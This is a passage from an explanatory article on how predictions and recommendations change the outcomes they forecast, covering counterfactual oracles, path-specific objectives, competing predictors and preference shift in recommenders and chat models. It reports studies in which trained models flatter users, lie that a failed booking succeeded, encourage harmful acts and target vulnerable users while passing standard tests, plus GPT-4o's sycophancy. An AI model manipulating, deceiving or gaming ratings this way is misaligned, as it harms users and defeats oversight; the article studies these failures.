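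Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle gives inaccurate forecasts if publishing them changes the outcome. In the biased coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, the oracle learns only from tosses that no forecast influenced, so it arrives at θ = 0.2, which is neither the stable point nor the optimum. Publishing its forecast of 70% raises the actual chance to 74%. This shift of 4 percentage points is smaller than the shifts caused by the stable model (5 points) and the optimum (6.7 points).

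Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in the others. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network learns to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true when published.

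When a forecast serves as a warning, people may need to know what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of risks, which should ideally prove false because people act on them. It proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. Users can then read every answer, but the answers depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

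Erasure also hides only the current answer, and answers published earlier may have changed the world. Suppose developers run several oracles, each in its own market, and keep the one that scores best in erased episodes. They would favour an oracle whose published forecasts had made profits in its market easier to predict. To avoid this, they would have to score all the oracles on the same outcomes.

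Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the answers instead of the reward. The oracle chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Users read the answer before it is scored, so the oracle can still raise its score by choosing one that will come true because people believe it. The list limits the harm the oracle can do but doesn't remove this incentive.

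### Holding part of the world at a baseline

A news site cannot hide its recommendations from readers and still learn which ones they click. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a method that doesn't require hiding anything. Designers mark part of the world as *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Examples include readers' preferences and a market price that a trading system could profit from manipulating, perhaps illegally.

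Their *path-specific objective* scores an action a by the expected total reward if the agent takes a now and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate part, Z, takes the values it would have had after some default action ā. No path leads from the action through Z to this score, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

The table applies this to the two-day recommender, with the balanced article as the default. It adds a helpful article, which leaves the reader's interests unchanged but makes the reader more likely to return.

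| First article | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Clicks tomorrow with interests at the baseline | Actual total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sensational | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Helpful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Myopic training still favours the balanced article, and ordinary training still favours the sensational one. The path-specific objective favours the helpful article because it still counts later rewards that do not depend on changing the reader's interests.

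An outer loop that compares actual totals would select the sensational recommender, but one that compares path-specific totals would rank it last. Developers lose this protection if they later choose which version to release by counting actual clicks.

The agent may still exploit a change that it did not aim for. In another example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short way. The long way earns 1 point, while the short way earns 10 but requires the agent to push the person into a river first. If the person's position is marked as delicate and held fixed in the score, the agent takes the long way. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short way.

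### The causal model and the baseline

To calculate a path-specific score, designers need a causal model of how actions affect both the delicate part and everything else. Experiments alone generally cannot provide the score when effects last more than one step. Suppose a helpful article brings a reader back tomorrow, and tomorrow's reading changes the reader's interests. The score has to include the extra visit but exclude the change in interests it causes. No experiment can produce a reader who makes the visit but keeps the interests of someone who stayed away, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions.

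Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three baselines. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate part would develop under a policy that the designers trust. Designers who cannot simulate the whole system can use a rule for how that part usually changes, or hold it at its present value. A fixed value is easiest to calculate, but it would score a recommender on readers' old interests if they changed their minds for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

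The baseline must not depend on the action under evaluation. When an outer loop covers many steps, the baseline also must not depend on the learner's earlier actions. If developers reset the baseline every day to the reader's current interests, the sensational recommender would score 0.5 on the first day and 0.9 on the second, and selection would favour it again.

For a forecaster, the baseline also determines which forecast scores best. If the baseline is a coin that nobody has influenced, the best forecast is 70%, as with the counterfactual oracle. If the baseline is the coin as last observed, the method amounts to repeated retraining and leads to a forecast of 75%.

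Several earlier methods fit the same scheme. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy as the baseline but draws a separate action from it. Context swapping uses other copies of the environment as the baseline. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that if learners later return to copies they have already influenced, context swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

They tested their objective in the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. The recommenders learned by gradient descent as before, but population-based training copied those with the best path-specific scores. Across 100 random seeds, interests changed less than under ordinary selection. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. The three baselines gave similar results and added less than 15% to the training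 time.

This directly supports the claim about outer loops, since the researchers changed only the score used for copying. But they knew the exact rules by which the simulated readers' interests changed, which a real site would have to estimate. Interests still drifted under the new objective, because simulated readers came to like whatever they saw.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Competition between predictors can remove the gain from influence without a model of what would have happened otherwise. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision maker who asks for a forecast of each possible action's outcome and takes the action with the best forecast. A single predictor can score better by making a good but uncertain action look bad, so that the decision maker takes a more predictable one. Hudson gives each of two or more predictors its own accuracy score minus the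 average score of the others. Steering the decision maker towards a predictable action then helps all honest predictors equally, so none gains an advantage. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. The proof assumes that all predictors know these probabilities, that they reach an equilibrium, and that the decision maker follows a suitable rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each action. The actions must also be detailed enough that forecasts can affect the outcome only through the choice of action. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, this training prevented manipulation and reduced it in models that had already learned it. If two forecasters of the biased coin competed in this way and someone published the average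 of their forecasts, both forecasting 75%, the stable point, would be an equilibrium.

### Estimating what a prediction does

Researchers in performative prediction also study what would have happened under a different prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the quantity they want to estimate as

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

M is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. The *do* marks an intervention on the prediction, rather than an observation of what a model predicted. M stays the same when developers deploy a new model, but the ordinary relation between features and outcomes may change.

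Ignoring this can substantially increase a model's error. If each unit of prediction changes the outcome by α, and a model was the best fit to outcomes under the old predictions, its squared error rises when its own predictions replace them. The increase is α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. In the video app with ε = 0.5, changing every prediction by 4 hours would add 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the squared error.

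An erasure event is a randomised experiment that compares giving a prediction with giving none, although the oracle learns from only one of the two conditions. To estimate M in full, developers need to see how similar people respond to different predictions. Random noise added to protect privacy can provide this variation, but only across predictions that the old system might have given the same person. Regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random to learn the rates' effects.

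Developers can also compare outcomes for people just above and just below a cutoff, who differ little except in their prediction. Without further assumptions, the comparison holds only near the cutoff, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates for gradual changes to a model, not for large ones.

Developers can use an estimate of the effect to train a learner that exploits its influence or one that has no reason to. For the coin, they could learn that publishing model θ gives a chance of heads of 0.7 + 0.2θ. From this formula they could calculate either the optimum or the stable point. They could also calculate the counterfactual oracle's answer if they assume that publishing a forecast of 50% has the same effect as publishing nothing.

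### Predictors with no stake in their effects

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict events but have no goals of its own. It warned that an AI that maximised its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable. Even an AI that only tried to be correct might in effect choose between self-fulfilling prophecies.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a set of prior assumptions. Neither its training objective nor its updates may depend on what happens when someone deploys its answers. Developers also may not choose between saved versions on that basis, because the choice would then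 act as an outer training loop. They may record the effects of deployment, but only as data for a later training run. Over several runs, this resembles repeated retraining, so the data could still drift even though no run rewards the drift.

The predictor must nevertheless be able to forecast the effects of its own answers. Let Q(y | do(q)) be its probability for an event y if someone publishes the forecast q. A separate program, called the scaffold, looks for a forecast that satisfies

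q = Q(y | do(q)).

For the biased coin, this gives the stable point. In the bank-run example, three forecasts satisfy the equation, and the scaffold has to choose one. Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a related proposal for oracles that can answer with a set of values, notes that the design moves the problem of multiple consistent forecasts from the predictor to the scaffold.

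Bengio and colleagues define having no stake in the outcome as a symmetry. If one exchanges possible futures while preserving the past and the prior probabilities, training must proceed in the same way. They prove that the exact posterior has the corresponding symmetry. They also show a limit of this definition with an example in which a number moves up or down by 1 at each step and the published forecast influences the direction. A symmetric predictor can steer the number towards zero, which the exchange leaves in place, but it cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5.

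Their main theorem concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind a *guardrail*, a check that withholds answers if the predictor expects them to make a specified harm too much more likely. It states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

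The theorem follows by simple algebra from the assumption that such a C exists, and the bound is useful only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. They do not prove either claim, and acknowledge that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. They also list requirements for preparing the training data but do not give a finished algorithm.

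Random initialisation almost never produces an accurate predictor, so sampling randomly initialised predictors is a poor way to estimate how many accurate ones are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

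## Shift that occurs without any incentive

The data can shift even after developers remove every reward for shifting it. For example, a recommender shows people what they like now, what they see changes their tastes, and the next update fits the new tastes.

Suppose a site covers only politics and sport. A reader clicks a politics article with probability s and a sports article with probability 1 − s. Every article moves the reader's interest a tenth of the way towards its topic, so s becomes 0.9s + 0.1 after a politics article and 0.9s after a sports article. A purely myopic recommender estimates s from recent clicks and shows whichever topic is more likely to get a click now, so a reader who starts at s = 0.52 sees only politics. The table compares this with choosing topics at random.

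| Articles shown | Interest in politics, myopic recommender | Average interest in politics, random topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 72% | 51% |
| 10 | 83% | 51% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% |

A reader who starts at 48% moves towards sport in the same way. No update rewards the recommender for changing the reader, yet the click rate rises from about 50% to nearly 100%.

Making the recommender myopic has no effect in this example. A recommender that maximised clicks over the reader's whole future would show the same articles, because the topic that gets more clicks now also does more to strengthen the reader's leaning. Myopic training prevents a shift only if the first step towards it lowers the immediate reward, as the sensational article does in the two-day example.

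### Evidence from recommender systems

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analyse a similar loop. They prove that, under mild conditions, if a system keeps showing someone the same item, the person's interest in it will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began. Roughly, there must be a level above which interest can always rise further and below which it can always fall further.

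They also simulated a user who saw five items at each of 5,000 steps, with each click or missed click slightly changing the user's interest in that item. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that chose the items with the strongest reinforcement, a strategy that also maximises clicks in the long run. A greedy recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly came second, followed by two algorithms that had to learn those interests from clicks, and then by random choice. More accurate knowledge of the user's tastes therefore sped up the drift, even when the recommender used it only to choose the best items for the current step.

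*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and long-horizon training. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the recommended items could satisfy more easily. Users with certain preferences also chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The long-horizon recommender moved users strongly towards one region of the preference space, and the myopic one moved them less far in the same direction.

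The long-horizon recommender achieved total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic one. Valuing the chosen items by the users' initial preferences reduced these totals to −0.08 and 1.99. Even under the myopic recommender, users chose items they would originally have valued only about a third as highly. The researchers built the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

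Evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, which found that the recommended films and the ones people engaged with became less diverse over time. They also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers or filter bubbles, and a 2015 study of Facebook that found users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm. All these studies predate 2019, so they provide little evidence about current recommenders.

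### Chat models trained on user feedback

Myopic training still rewards a chat model for flattery within a single response. If the flattery also makes the user more confident in a false belief, that lasting change is a side effect that can occur even if training doesn't reward it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to users, then learned from the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. The model had been safety-trained and mostly behaved well at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

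| Setting | Length in steps | What the model learned to do | Where the influence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that the user already wanted | Within one step |
| Politics | 1 | Agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme | Within one step |
| Booking | 2 | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, which the user could not check | Mainly within one step |
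| Advice | 2 | Leave out the risks of a harmful act, so that the user tried it, enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards | Across steps |

The advice setting was the only one where the model clearly gained by changing the user first and benefiting later. Training each response on its own rating would remove that gain, but it would not stop the model from praising a user's plan to take drugs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic.

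Selection also contributed, because the researchers evaluated the version with the highest user ratings, as they expected a developer to do. They tried training over horizons of up to ten steps, but this did not significantly increase the harm. They attribute the lack of a significant increase to unstable training, so it is only weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

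A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

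That reward acted within one step, since training rated individual responses. Selection then favoured the same behaviour when OpenAI launched the model because users in a small A/B test liked it, although some expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training rewarded the model for changing users over many conversations, so myopic training would probably not have prevented the problem.

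A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Training on long-term satisfaction could penalise flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward a model for making users easier to satisfy, which is the incentive that myopic training is meant to remove.

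### Feedback while the weights stay fixed

Pan, Jones and colleagues studied feedback loops that run while a language model is in use. Suppose a model manages a shop's social media account and is told to increase engagement. It reads how many replies each earlier post received and makes the next post more like the one that received the most. If angry posts get the most replies, the posts become angrier. The model in effect searches over deployments, as derivative-free methods do, but it stores the results in the text it reads instead of in its weights.

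The model's instructions supply the objective, and its access to past results supplies the feedback. Stopped gradients and decoupled approval act on neither.

A conversation can form a similar loop even if nobody has given the model a goal such as engagement. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, describes reports of "delusional spirals". Users said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. Relatives who read the conversations said that users had come to treat the supportive language as part of their evidence. Training on ratings may have made the model agreeable, but the user's beliefs and the model's replies then reinforced each other while the model's weights stayed fixed. These are individual reports,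 so they do not establish how often this happens.

Stored memories can carry such a loop from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Limiting the shift itself

Since shift can occur without an incentive, some researchers try to limit how far it goes. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes in preference that designers are willing to trust, and penalise a recommender for departing from them. Their two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender chose items at random, which approximates having no recommender.

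The penalised recommender is rewarded for an item's engagement under the user's current preferences and under both baselines, weighted equally. An item therefore scores well only if the user likes it now and would also have liked it without the recommender's influence. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
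|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked best with a long horizon, because a recommender must consider its later scores to avoid drift that would lower them. A myopic recommender chooses only what scores best at each moment. But the penalty, like a reward for constant interests, gives a long-horizon recommender an incentive to control its users' preferences, so developers lose some of the protection that myopic training offers.

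This penalty would not stop the two-topic loop. The reader's initial interest in politics is 52%, and random articles would leave it slightly above 50% on average. Politics therefore scores higher than sport under both baselines and under current interests, so the recommender would still show only politics.

A hard limit would stop the shift. Suppose interest in politics is not allowed to exceed 62%, ten points above its starting value. The recommender then has to show sport whenever another politics article would break the limit. This lowers the expected number of clicks over the first ten articles from 6.9 to 4.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items.

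Such limits depend on measuring the shift, ideally before deployment. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past recommendations and choices, then used it to simulate how users would respond to a new recommender. The model ranked recommenders correctly, but it could badly underestimate the damage. For an unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained in this simulation, it predicted a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36. Earlier recommenders may already have changed existing users' tastes, so their present tastes are a poor baseline. The researchers propose inferring the original tastes from later behaviour.

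Averages over all users can hide harm to a few. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, only 2% of users in the therapy setting would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. To find such harm, developers would have to examine the users most at risk separately, which is difficult if they do not know who those users are.

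Monitoring can also lead to a reset. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback replaces the model but does not reverse any change in its users. Clearing a model's memory or starting a new conversation doesn't reverse such changes either, but it does remove the text that keeps a run-time loop going.

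### Changes that people would endorse

Limits on shift can also block changes that people would welcome, such as a reader's growing interest in politics after a good explanation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, so their penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

The choice of baseline can make this worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if a system kept showing them to him. By his preferences at the time of each exposure, the first is worth −100 and each later one +100. A system that adds up these values over more than two steps will convert him. Judging every exposure by Bob's initial preferences protects him from this. But if he already believes the theories when the system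 starts, the same rule makes the system show them to him forever, which the paper calls "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences could likewise reinforce unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise come to question.

The numbers alone are not enough to tell which changes are good. The same numbers could describe a Bob who hates exercise at first and is later glad he took it up. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is the best policy in many settings.

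A similar problem arises when developers try to make a model less responsive to its users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a user's influence can also stop a model from changing its answer when the user gives a good reason. Its experiments on altering models' internal activity are preliminary.

People often help friends whose preferences are changing, even when they have no theory of which preferences should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues take this as a reason to be cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could also learn to make acceptable trade-offs.
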